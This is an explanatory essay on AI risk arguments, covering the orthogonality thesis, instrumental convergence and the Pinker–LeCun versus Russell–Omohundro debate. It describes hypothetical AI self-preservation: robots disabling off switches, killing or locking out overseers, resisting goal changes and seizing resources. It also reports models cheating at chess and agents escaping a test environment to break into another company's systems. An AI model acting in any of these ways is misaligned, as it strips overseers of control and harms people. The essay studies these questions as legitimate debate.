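# Power and motive in AI risk arguments: can a system's capability be separated from its goals?

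## What capability, power and motive mean in arguments about AI risk

Some researchers argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control and do very serious harm, up to human extinction. Their case depends on both what future systems will be able to do and what they will aim to do. Critics reply that this case conflates the two. They say people see machines becoming more intelligent and assume, from experience of ambitious humans, that the machines will want to rule. Defenders answer that capability and goals are connected, because a capable system with almost any goal has reasons to gain power.

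The simplest example is Stockfish, a free chess program that beats every human player. It looks ahead through possible continuations, scores the positions they lead to, and plays the move with the best prospects. If its user assigns it more processor cores, it searches further and plays better. But it never tries to get more cores, for example by looking for idle machines on the network, because it can only choose among legal chess moves, and none of them would give it more cores. This limit has nothing to do with how well it plays. What would have to change for such a program to try to get more computing power?

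Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from a European-funded research project, argues that a program's goal has meaning only inside the search space its designers defined, so no amount of computing power could carry a chess program outside the game. The post concedes that this limit no longer holds if designers widen the search space. If they teach chess to a military drone that can already identify and kill combatants, they should not be surprised when it kills its opponent. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro considers a robot that acts in the physical world and whose goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. Computing power and money are worth having for that robot because both help it win. His conclusion therefore does not apply to a program confined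 to chess, such as Stockfish. General-purpose AI models are closer to the robot. Palisade Research found that such models sometimes tried to hack Stockfish when set to play against it, according to Slashdot's *When AI Thinks It Will Lose, It Sometimes Cheats, Study Finds*.

### Capability, motive and goals

Capability means what a system can bring about if it tries, regardless of what it actually tries to do. A grandmaster who loses on purpose to please a child is still able to win. Similarly, Stockfish has a setting that makes it pick weaker moves for beginners without removing its ability to find strong ones.

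Motive means whatever in a system directs its capability towards some outcomes and not others, and using the word does not imply that the system has feelings. Calling a program's moves "directed at winning" predicts that the program will adapt them to changes in the position but not to changes in the colour of the squares on the screen. Even Responsible Intelligent Systems, which denies that present programs have goals in the way people do, accepts that describing them this way is useful to designers.

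A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach another goal. For Omohundro's robot, winning is a final goal and gaining computing power is an instrumental one. In principle, one can tell them apart by asking whether the system would still pursue a goal that no longer helped it to reach another. If extra computing power stopped helping the robot to win, a purely instrumental interest in it would disappear.

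"Intelligence" is harder to define, and the choice of definition matters a great deal. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) adopts Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition, by which an agent is more intelligent the better it can reach its goals across many different environments. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses the word to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. Both definitions leave open which goals the agent has. Anyone who thinks that real intelligence includes the ability to judge goals will think they omit something important.

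### Beliefs, goals and a rule for choosing

Much of the formal work on AI risk pictures an agent as beliefs plus goals plus a rule for choosing. The beliefs give the probability of each outcome, supposing the agent takes a certain action. The goals give each outcome a number, its utility, which is higher for outcomes the agent ranks higher. The usual rule is to take the action with the highest expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities:

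$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

where *a* is an action and *o* runs over the possible outcomes.

Suppose a chess robot assigns a utility of 1 to winning tonight's match and 0 to anything else. If it plays at once, it has a 60 per cent chance of winning, so its expected utility is 0.6. If it rents a faster computer first, there is a 10 per cent chance that the installation overruns and it forfeits the match, but otherwise it has an 80 per cent chance of winning. Renting has an expected utility of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the robot rents the computer even though nobody gave it the goal of having computers.

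If the robot's designers subtract 0.2 from the utility of any outcome in which it has spent money, the expected utility of renting falls to 0.52 and the robot plays at once, though it is as good at chess as before. It also plays at once if its goal is unchanged but it believes that installations fail three times in ten, because renting then has an expected utility of 0.56. An onlooker who sees only the choice cannot tell whether it came from a goal that penalizes spending or a belief that installations often fail.

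Stockfish never considers renting computing power, because it compares only chess moves. A chess program would have a motive to acquire computing power only if it had actions that reach beyond the board, beliefs that connect those actions with winning, and a goal that still favours them despite their drawbacks. Such actions and beliefs are capabilities, though not chess capabilities, and a system will gain many of them as it becomes more general. Motive is therefore harder to separate from capability in a general system than in Stockfish.

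David Hume gave a well-known earlier account of this division of labour between beliefs and goals in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his eighteenth-century *Treatise of Human Nature*. He argued that reason alone can never move anyone to act. A merchant adds up his accounts with a customer only because he wants to pay a debt or go to market. He uses arithmetic to learn what a sum will do, but the arithmetic doesn't give him the desire. Hume concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He thought a passion could be unreasonable only if it rested on a belief in something that does not exist, or led a person to choose means that would not achieve the end. Without such a mistake, he thought, it is not contrary to reason even to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of a finger.

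Hume's account closely matches the modern picture. His reason corresponds to the beliefs and the working out of consequences, and his passions to the utilities, although people feel passions and a utility is only a number. He also had the idea of an instrumental goal. He wrote that when I will an action only as a means to an end, I must become indifferent to it once I discover that it will not bring about that end.

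Hume also remarked that some desires, benevolence among them, are so calm that people mistake them for conclusions of reason. If he is right, a thoughtful person who acts kindly does so because of a desire they already had, not because of intelligence alone. A machine without that desire would not become kind just by becoming more intelligent. Many philosophers think Hume was wrong about this, which is one reason the dispute about AI continues.

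### Two senses of power

"Power" has two meanings in this debate. Power as options is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals from one's present position. Thomas Hobbes similarly defined a person's power as the present means to some future good, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* cites as a classic definition. Power over people, in the sense that matters for AI risk, is a narrower and more dangerous kind of power, the ability to override or remove human control. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Steven Lukes at first rejected definitions of power as mere ability because they hide the fact that people exercise power over others, though he later revised his view.

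Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proposed a way to measure power in the sense of having options. Roughly, they average how well an agent could do at each of many possible goals from its current position. In a small example, each place the agent might end up has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1. An agent confined to one place gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can choose the better of two places gets 2/3, and one that can choose the best of three would get 3/4. An agent with more options therefore has more power by this measure, whatever its actual goal. A grandmaster locked in a cell has lost power because fewer options are available, even though the grandmaster's skill is unchanged.

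An argument about AI risk can go wrong by treating power in the sense of having options as if it were power over people. For example, one might argue that more power helps with almost any goal, so capable systems will tend to seek power, and therefore will tend to seek power over us. The premise is plausible if "power" means options. But a robot that rents a faster computer has more options than before, and its owner can still switch it off. To conclude that the robot would tend to seek power over its owner, we need to assume further that human control keeps it from something worth having given its goal, and that it would lose less by removing that control than it would gain.

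That premise will sometimes be true, since a person who holds the robot's off switch limits what the robot can do tomorrow. It is still a separate claim, and it depends on the system's situation as well as its goal. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents that give great weight to the future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why seeking power in their sense tends to disempower anyone else.

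### The orthogonality thesis and its two readings

Bostrom gave the claim that intelligence and goals are separate its standard name, the orthogonality thesis. He describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay or calculating the digits of pi forever. He allows some exceptions in extreme cases. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that strongly wanted to be unintelligent, and could alter itself, might not stay intelligent for long.

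Hume's view would support the thesis, but Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if some beliefs motivate by themselves. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs, might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring them, or might have a design so alien that it contains nothing much like a belief or a desire. Bostrom also distinguishes intelligence from rationality in any richer sense. He uses Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pains that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan superbly, and his planning would determine what he managed to do.

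Read strictly, the thesis is that almost any pairing of intelligence and goal is logically possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that a pairing may be possible without being easy to build. Yet readers often take the thesis to mean that an agent's intelligence gives no information about its goals. The word "orthogonal" encourages this reading, and so do some of the thesis's supporters. The abstract of Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* introduces the thesis as the idea that goals and intelligence levels are "independent of each other", but then argues for a narrower claim. This claim is that highly intelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, and that people able to build human-level AI could give it a very wide range of goals.

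The difference is easy to see away from AI. A person of any income can live at almost any address, but an address still tells you a good deal about the occupant's income. In symbols, independence would mean

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{intelligence}) = P(\text{goal})$$

whereas possibility means only that nothing rules the pairing out.

The possibility reading refutes the claim that a sufficiently intelligent machine is bound to see that a foolish or cruel goal is mistaken, but it doesn't show how likely an intelligent machine is to have such a goal. Everitt and colleagues move from the claim that any intelligence is compatible with any goal to the claim that beneficial goals "will not emerge automatically" as a system gets smarter. This step is sound if "automatically" means "necessarily". As a forecast of what engineers will find when they train capable systems, the second claim needs separate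 evidence.

Even if a system's intelligence gave no information about its goals, it would not follow that dangerous goals are likely. Designers do not choose goals at random, so nearly all AI systems, whatever their intelligence, might still have the goals their designers intended. Anyone who argues that dangerous goals are likely therefore has to explain how AI systems get their goals.

### How capability and motive might be related

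Independence is the simplest proposal in the debate, and people on opposite sides draw on the idea behind it. Critics of AI risk arguments say that intelligence does not make a system want to dominate, Bostrom says that it does not make a system benevolent, and they could both be right.

A second proposal, instrumental convergence, links capability to instrumental goals and lets final goals vary. This is the claim that some instrumental goals, such as survival and resources, serve such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. A robot built to win at chess and a robot built to compute pi have unrelated final goals, but both might rent a faster computer. Bostrom and Omohundro hold this view, which is compatible with the orthogonality thesis because that thesis is about final goals.

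Capability could also stop being a means and become an end. A robot that began gathering computing power in order to win might keep gathering it after it stopped helping. Hume's test would then give a different answer, because the robot's interest in computing power would continue after it was no longer useful. The practical remedy would also be different, because a designer would not remove that interest by satisfying the original goal or by making computing power useless for it.

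Other philosophers expect intelligence to affect the goals themselves. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon distinguish skill at finding means to a goal from a broader intelligence that can also reflect on goals. A chess robot with the broader kind might consider whether winning at chess is worthwhile. Whether this contradicts Bostrom's orthogonality thesis depends on how strong the claim is. The thesis is false if reflection must improve bad goals, because some pairings of intelligence and goal would then be impossible. If reflection only tends to improve them, the thesis still holds as a claim about what is possible, but not as a claim that intelligence and goals are independent.

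The remaining proposal starts from how engineers now make AI systems. They train a large network by adjusting its internal numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing a goal and a planning program separately. Any skill or motive the network ends up with comes from that one process, so training could tie capability to motive in a way that no reasoning about possible minds would reveal. The network might learn the intended goal along with the skill, or it might learn some other goal that happened to earn the same score during training.

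## The view that fear of AI confuses intelligence with the wish to dominate

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, agrees with Bostrom that intelligence and goals are separate, and sees this as a reason not to fear a machine takeover. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) asked why a superhumanly intelligent robot would want to depose its masters. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he wrote. He thought people who expect robots to want power were projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He found it telling that many of them never imagine AI developing along female lines, able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate anyone.

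Pinker set out the argument at greater length in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), an extract from which appeared in Popular Science as *We’re told to fear robots*. He argues that intelligence and ambition come together in people because natural selection, which is a competition, produced brains that reason well and also want to beat rivals and amass resources. In his view, nothing in reasoning itself requires those wants, and an AI that people designed could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures who use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for humans to eat. He considers the fear that clever machines will conquer us about as sensible as the fear that jet planes, which already outfly eagles, will swoop down and seize our cattle.

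Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), ties the distinction between intelligence and motive to two kinds of mechanism. He credits Alan Turing with explaining reasoning as computation, and Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, with explaining purpose as control. A system has a purpose in Wiener's sense if it compares its current state with a goal state and acts to reduce the difference. A thermostat set to 20 degrees does this when it turns on the heating in a 17-degree room. A cleverer thermostat might learn how fast the room warms, but it would still heat the room to 20, because nothing it learned would change the setting.

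The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They compare intelligence to horns and sharp claws, which help an animal survive but do not give it a drive to dominate. They note that among other intelligent animals, female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and only the males compete, occasionally, for access to females. LeCun and Zador conclude that the pursuit of dominance is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. They argue that AI systems never had to evolve a survival instinct, so their intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it".

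### The steps of the argument

Laid out as premises and a conclusion, the argument is roughly this:

1. By definition, intelligence is skill at finding means to goals, and it does not supply the goals.
2. As a matter of biology, humans wish to dominate because natural selection rewarded that wish in their ancestors.
3. As a matter of design, AI systems get their goals from the people who build them, and did not evolve by natural selection.
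4. Also as a matter of design, the builders have no reason to include a wish to dominate.
5. Therefore we have no reason to expect an intelligent AI to want to dominate people.

The biological premise is plausible, and the elephants illustrate it well. Males and females of one species are presumably about equally intelligent, so intelligence cannot explain why the males fight more. But the premise rules out only one source of ambition, and it concerns only contests between rivals. People have done great harm to animals they never wished to dominate. Orangutans, for example, are endangered largely because people clear their forests for timber and palm oil. An AI could harm people in a similar way without any wish to dominate them.

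Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, introduces the fear of AI with a story from *AI 2027*, a forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In one of the forecast's endings, a superintelligent AI covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, then kills nearly everyone because people have become "too much of an impediment". The story does not depend on the AI wanting to rule people, so someone who finds it preposterous needs a different objection, such as that no AI could have such powers or that no designers would leave one with such goals.

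In a conversation with Pinker, published as Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), the computer scientist Stuart Russell said he knew of no serious thinker on existential risk who believed that a will to dominance was the problem. The worry is that a system would seek resources as a means to whatever goals it had. Pinker had already answered one version of this argument, which holds that any intelligent system must preserve itself because it cannot reach its goal if it does not exist. He said that his iPhone does nothing to stop him from dropping it into a toilet, and that a honeybee that stings an intruder dies for its colony.

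These examples refute the claim that every complex system must try to survive. But an iPhone, like Stockfish, does not compare futures in which it exists with futures in which it doesn't, so it is little evidence about systems that do. The bee dies when its death helps the colony, as we would expect if survival were only a means to an end. We would need to know how often an AI's destruction would serve its goals better than its survival.

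LeCun and Zador's comparison of intelligence to horns fails for the same reason. Horns don't help a ram work out what it could gain by fighting, but intelligence can help an agent work out that power would be useful, whether or not it wants power for its own sake.

The premises about design are more open to doubt. One objection is that AI systems do undergo something like natural selection. The main source for this idea is *Natural Selection Favors AIs Over Humans*, a paper by Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. *The selfish machine*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes the paper as arguing that competition among companies and militaries will favour selfish systems that seek dominance, much as competition among animals did. The outcome depends on what buyers reward. Breeders have selected dogs for thousands of years, and most of their dogs are both able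 and obedient. Pinker told Russell that nobody would buy a phone that cried and refused to do as it was told when its battery ran low. That is a fair point about faults that buyers can see, but a company might not notice subtle disobedience in its system, or might tolerate it if the system earned more than its rivals' systems did.

Another objection is that training may give a system goals that its engineers never intended. Large language models, for example, begin by learning to predict human writing, which contains much rivalry and ambition. Such a model might pick up some of the human wish for power, even though it did not evolve through competition for mates. Pinker's argument about the evolved human brain does not address this possibility. Experiments are needed to find out whether it happens in practice.

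### A premise that both sides accept

Pinker's definition of intelligence commits him to something very close to the orthogonality thesis, as he knows. In the Future of Life Institute conversation, he called the thesis a "fancy-schmancy way of referring to Hume's distinction". He said that what you want and how to get it are logically independent questions, and he expected Russell to agree.

He qualified this by arguing that people who need to persuade others cannot do so by insisting that only their own interests count, so discussion pushes them towards treating everyone's interests alike. But by his own account, this holds only for someone whose interests depend on how others treat them. An AI that could achieve its goals without human cooperation would not face this pressure.

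The two sides therefore start from much the same premise but disagree about what to expect from it. Some critics think risk writers have forgotten that the premise does not settle how likely a dangerous goal is. Arepo (2026) recalls in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* having written an essay against the orthogonality thesis when it seemed to be a core motivation for many predictions of doom. The usual criticism is that risk writers defend the thesis as a claim about what is possible and then treat it as a forecast. According to these critics, risk writers observe that only a tiny share of possible goals would leave room for human beings, and conclude that a superintelligent system would almost certainly have one of the others.

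That conclusion follows only if the system's goal is something like a random draw. If people could live safely with a thousand out of a million possible goals, a random draw would produce a safe one one time in a thousand. But if engineers aim for a safe goal and succeed nine times in ten, their success rate would be the same even with a billion possible goals. Similarly, most of what people type makes sense, even though most possible strings of letters are gibberish. The criticism does not show that the danger is small, however, because engineers might miss far more often than one time in ten.

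The same criticism applies to Pinker. His remark that no law forces intelligent agents to become conquerors shows only that they need not become conquerors. He adds that a designed AI could "just as easily" think like a shmoo, but this is a claim about likelihood, which the evolutionary story cannot establish.

In support, Pinker appeals to the good sense of engineers. In a 2015 essay he called it bizarre to think that roboticists would not build in safeguards as they went along. In 2019 he added evidence that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. This is good reason to expect engineers to correct many faults in AI systems. But Pinker attributes the improvement largely to feedback from accident statistics, which means that people learned from accidents and could still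 change the design afterwards. The record is less reassuring about a failure in which people lost control the first time it happened.

### Would a brilliant system misread its instructions?

Pinker's second argument concerns stories about accidents, in which people give an AI a harmless goal and it causes disaster by pursuing that goal too literally. For example, an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town, and one told to make paper clips turns everything within reach into paper clips, including human bodies.

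Pinker calls these stories self-refuting because, he argues, they require designers clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world untested. The machine must also be able to work out how to rewire brains but not what people meant. In the Popular Science extract, he writes that the ability to balance conflicting goals "is intelligence", not an extra that engineers might forget to add. He says the same of the ability to interpret a speaker's intentions in context. He adds that only a robot in a television comedy would respond to "Grab the waiter" by lifting the head waiter over its head.

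This does not fit easily with his first argument. If goals are separate from intelligence, a system can understand exactly what its designers meant and give that knowledge no weight. A clever tax adviser may know what the legislature intended a rule to do and use that knowledge to find a way round it.

Suppose the dam's controller maximizes expected utility and must lower the water to a certain level by morning. If it opens the gates gradually, it has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding. If it opens them fully, the chance is 99 per cent, but the flood will certainly destroy the town below. If success has a utility of 1 and nothing else counts, opening the gates fully has an expected utility of 0.99, against 0.95 for opening them gradually. The controller therefore floods the town, even if it has predicted every death and knows that its designers would be appalled. If we now subtract 0.5 from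 the utility of any outcome in which the town floods, the expected utility of opening the gates fully falls to 0.49. The controller then opens them gradually, although its understanding of its designers hasn't improved.

Pinker therefore has to choose whether intelligence includes caring about what people intended. If it does, intelligence and goals are not fully separate, and he can no longer say that being smart is not the same as wanting something. If it doesn't, a brilliant system could still do terrible things in pursuit of a badly chosen goal. Russell accused him of using "intelligent" to mean that a system always behaves as we would wish. That definition removes the problem, Russell said, but engineers still have to find out how to build such a system.

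Pinker's reply to Russell was that a system with a single goal would be "self-evidently unintelligent", and that even ordinary machines serve several goals at once. Car makers install brakes and a muffler as well as an engine. Russell answered that many goals still add up to one ranking of possible futures. In symbols, a system with *k* goals might rank each future *x* by

$$U(x) = w_1u_1(x) + w_2u_2(x) + \dots + w_ku_k(x)$$

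where each *u* measures how well the future does on one goal and each *w* is that goal's weight. Anything that the designers left out of the list counts for nothing, whether the list has one entry or a thousand. Russell's example is the colour of the sky, which nobody would think to include. If turning it orange with pink stripes helped even slightly with the goals on the list, a powerful enough system would do it, and a lot of people would be very upset.

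Russell's argument is logically stronger, but Pinker's can be improved. Engineers could make "do what the user means" the system's goal. Its skill at interpreting people would then serve that goal, and it would get better at following instructions as it became more intelligent. Nobody would need to write out a complete list of human values. Pinker's two arguments would also be consistent with each other, because the good behaviour would come from a goal that the designers chose.

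The open question is whether engineers can reliably give a system that goal, and tell whether they have succeeded. A system whose only goal was high ratings from its users would also try hard to work out what they meant, and might behave the same way until it found an easier way to get the ratings. Pinker would rely on testing, but Russell replied that testing has limits even for simple devices. Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of examples and still missed an error in its arithmetic. Russell still told Pinker that he did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, partly because he expected early warnings.

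### What has changed since 2018

Pinker's early essays combined these arguments with claims about the state of AI, several of which are now out of date. In 2015 he doubted that anyone would ever have a lasting economic motive to build a machine that matched the human mind, and he called progress "hype-defyingly slow". In 2018 he wrote that, as far as he knew, there were no projects to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system able to do most of what people can do. This was doubtful even then, since both DeepMind and OpenAI had said they aimed to build one.

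It is also hard to reconcile with *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a public statement Pinker has since signed. Its signatories accuse the AI company Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control even as the company "races to build it first". Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) dates the statement to 18 November 2026. Pinker's signature commits him to the view that a company is trying to build such AI, but not to the view that it would escape control, because the statement attributes that warning to Anthropic.

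In 2018 Pinker also described each AI system as an "idiot savant", with little ability to handle problems outside its own field. Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, recalls that Pinker was still more impressed by the blunders of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, than by its abilities. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander has since listed several of Pinker's doubts that later models proved wrong. For example, GPT-3 failed to count the trophies on a table after someone added one. Pinker guessed that larger models would not overcome such failures, but GPT-4 did. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, writes that by October 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. He adds that the models that are best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets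 and forecasting political events, often without specific training in those skills.

These mistakes were about capability and don't affect the claim that intelligence is not desire. But they do weaken the case for relying on engineers. Slow progress was supposed to give people time to find and correct faults at every stage, and a system that does one narrow task can do only limited damage if its goals are wrong.

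Pinker has not given up the main argument. In September 2026, after Alexander challenged him to a public debate, Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, stood by his view that most of the doom scenarios are preposterous, beginning with the one about paper clips. The first argument Alexander quotes from the letter is about capability. Pinker argues that intelligence is a mechanism that is good at some problems and not others, and that no system can know the world without observing it and experimenting on it. In November, he appeared on the podcast episode *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), whose notes include the older question of whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power. LeCun was also still arguing with fellow AI researcher Yoshua Bengio about the dangers of AI in 2026.

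Pinker also claimed in 2018 that no AI program had "made a move toward taking over the lab", and that without human help an AI bent on power would be "an impotent brain in a vat". *What AI progress teaches us about human psychology* (Page, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI agents escaped from their test environment and hacked into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The agents got into computers they had no permission to use, though this was far from taking over a laboratory, let alone running the chip factories and power stations that Pinker says an AI would need. They could have broken in without any wish to dominate, since an agent might do so just to get something that would help with its task.

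## The view that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to seek power

The standard reply to Pinker, LeCun and Zador generalizes from cases like the Hugging Face break-in. Whatever a system is trying to achieve, it will usually do better if it keeps running, keeps the same goal, and has more money and computing power. Anyone who wants to switch it off, or who owns things it could use, is then an obstacle, even if the system has no wish to rule people.

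Omohundro (2007) gave an early and influential version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives*. He argued that AI systems with harmless goals could still do harm unless people designed them carefully. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that a system will have unless something explicitly counteracts it. Bostrom, who developed the idea in 2012, disliked the word because it suggests an urge that a person feels and may resist. He remarked that people do not normally have a drive to fill out their tax returns, but people with very different aims all do it because trouble over taxes would interfere with most of those aims.

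Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis says that goals such as survival help with a wide range of final goals, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue these instrumental goals. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's thesis, similarly separates a weak claim, that a typical AI design could end up with the drives he describes, from a strong claim, that it very likely would. It finds strong evidence for the weak claim in Omohundro's paper.

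### The drives and the reasoning behind them

The simplest argument concerns survival. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, observed that a machine built to win at chess has a reason to stay on, because "being turned off means that you play no chess". He wrote that his nine-year-old nephew understood this easily, though some very smart people still argued against it. Omohundro had earlier imagined a roboticist who keeps trying to unplug the chess robot. The robot might then do best by killing the roboticist, since nothing in its goal counts against murder. It would also have reason to guard against hackers and to keep copies of its data in several places.

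Bostrom argues that if an agent's goal extends some way into the future, the agent can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own survival. This reason can disappear for a program that can leave an exact copy of itself on another machine. It may lose nothing when one copy stops, because the other will carry on with the same goal.

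Bostrom thinks that for such programs, keeping the same final goal matters more than keeping the same body. Omohundro gives the example of someone who tries to change the chess robot's goal so that it also values playing checkers. Suppose the robot expects to win 900 games of chess next year, and after the change it would win 450 games of each. The new goal would count all 900 wins, but the robot has to decide using its current goal, by which it would lose 450 wins. It would still change its instrumental goals, for example by giving up one opening for a better one. Bostrom's side can use the same reasoning about final goals to answer philosophers who expect intelligent machines to revise bad goals.

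This drive has more exceptions than the others. Omohundro (2009) lists three in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 conference talk. A system might have an odd goal that refers to its own stored goal. It might delete part of a complicated goal to save memory, if it expected never to use that part. Or it might give itself a taste for revenge and let its rivals see this, to deter them from attacking it. Bostrom adds that an agent might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises because nobody would make deals with it otherwise. He also points out that people sometimes knowingly change their own values. For example, a person who decides to have a child may expect to come to value the child for its own sake.

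Omohundro suggests that a system might even accept "rehabilitation", meaning new law-abiding goals, to avoid imprisonment. A threat can therefore make an agent accept a change of goal it would otherwise resist, as long as people can still carry out the threat.

On this view, a system has reason to acquire resources because nearly every task uses some. The chess robot needs computing power, and it could use money to buy books and hire tutors. Omohundro concludes that the robot would have reason to break into computers and rob banks. It would also prefer to get resources early, because it could use them for longer and keep others from taking them first. If other people already own the resources, the robot could get them by trade, manipulation or theft, and its goal gives it no reason to prefer trade except where trade works better.

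Bostrom argues that a superintelligent AI with no rivals could have reason to keep acquiring resources, even though it would not need the status, friends or mates that rich people use much of their wealth to win. Advanced technology would give it far more uses for matter and energy than people have, and would make both much easier to collect. Even an AI that cared only about what happened on one planet could use material from elsewhere to build defences for that planet, or computers to work out how best to run it. Bostrom allows that agents that lack such technology, or that face competitors of similar strength, may often find that extra resources are not worth acquiring. His conclusion about unlimited acquisition therefore concerns an AI that has already outgrown all opposition, and gives much less indication of how one would behave before that point.

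Other drives sound more like good engineering. Omohundro expects systems to waste as little as possible, because a one-time effort to improve efficiency brings lasting benefits. He mentions solar and fusion energy among the possible results. Bostrom expects systems to value better technology, provided its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Both also expect systems to improve themselves, since a more intelligent agent is generally better at achieving its goal.

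Omohundro compared the resulting chess robot to "a paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess". His proposed remedy was to give systems cooperative goals and surround them with laws and enforcement like those that usually keep human sociopaths from doing harm. LeCun thinks designers would obviously include safeguards, so the two agree more than one might expect, but they differ over how hard it would be to find safeguards that work.

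### Russell's coffee robot

Stuart Russell's version of the argument uses a robot that fetches coffee instead of one that plays chess. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016), he argued that a robot whose only purpose was to fetch coffee would have a strong incentive to disable its off switch, because it could not fetch the coffee if it were switched off, and that it might even kill anyone who could interfere.

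Suppose that delivering the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, nothing else has any value to it, and there is a 0.01 probability that a person will switch it off on the way. If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected utility is 0.99. If it disables the switch, and can do so without any downside, it is certain to deliver the coffee and its expected utility is 1. It therefore disables the switch, even though it gains only 0.01.

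Suppose that the designers subtract 0.02 whenever the robot disables the switch. Disabling it is then worth 0.98, and the robot does better to leave it alone. But if the person becomes more likely to intervene, and the chance of a switch-off rises to 0.05, leaving the switch alone is worth only 0.95, so the robot disables it again.

| Chance of switch-off | Penalty for disabling | Value of leaving the switch alone | Value of disabling it |
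|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

In general, if the coffee is worth *V*, the chance of a switch-off is *p* and the penalty is *c*, the robot disables the switch when

$$pV > c$$

The left-hand side is what the robot expects to lose by leaving people in control. This loss depends on the people as well as the robot. Unfortunately, *p* is likely to be highest when the robot is doing something people badly want to stop.

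### The exchange between Russell and LeCun

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a Facebook discussion from 2019, in which Russell, Yoshua Bengio and others argued with LeCun and Zador after LeCun posted the pair's article. Russell imagined giving the coffee robot a button that switches off the human. If there is any chance that the human will switch off the robot, the robot will press the button, even if it has no hatred or survival instinct. Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation", and he is right as long as pressing the button has no downside for the robot's goal.

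LeCun replied first that the robot loses its interest in survival once it has brought the coffee, and that its owner can then turn it off. Russell did not respond to this. LeCun's point is true of a robot that wants to deliver one cup and knows it has done so, but it doesn't address the robot's behavior before the delivery. It also doesn't apply to an open-ended goal, such as making as much money as possible on the stock market, an example that a commenter named Elliot Olds had raised with LeCun.

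Even a limited goal can give an AI a reason to acquire resources. Bostrom imagines an AI that has made exactly 32 paper clips, as instructed, and goes on acquiring resources to keep rechecking the count. He says this happens only if the AI has nothing better to do and checking has no relevant drawback. If success is worth 1 and the AI is already 99.9 per cent sure of it, another check can add at most 0.001, so a penalty of 0.002 per check would stop it. LeCun's confidence in simple remedies looks justified in this case.

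His main reply was that only "unbelievably stupid" designers would give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, just as nobody builds cars without brakes. Russell answered that people build machines with badly chosen objectives all the time, such as social media systems that select whatever gets the most clicks. Richard Mallah, another participant, added that there are too many exceptions to write them all into an objective, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough.

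The coffee example shows that LeCun's reply is partly right. A penalty of 0.02 is the kind of simple safeguard he had in mind, and it works when the chance of a switch-off is 0.01. It fails when the chance is 0.05, even though the robot is the same. It also fails at the original 0.01 if the robot takes on a task worth 10, because its expected loss from obeying is then 0.1. A safe penalty would have to be larger than anything the robot could ever expect to lose by obeying.

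They could set the penalty at 1,000, which would easily be enough in all these examples, but they would also have to specify what counts as disabling the switch. If the penalty applies to cutting the wire but not to locking people out of the room, the robot can lock the door. Zador unintentionally gave an example when he said that an omnipotent robot would not need to kill anyone, since it could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell pointed out that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid.

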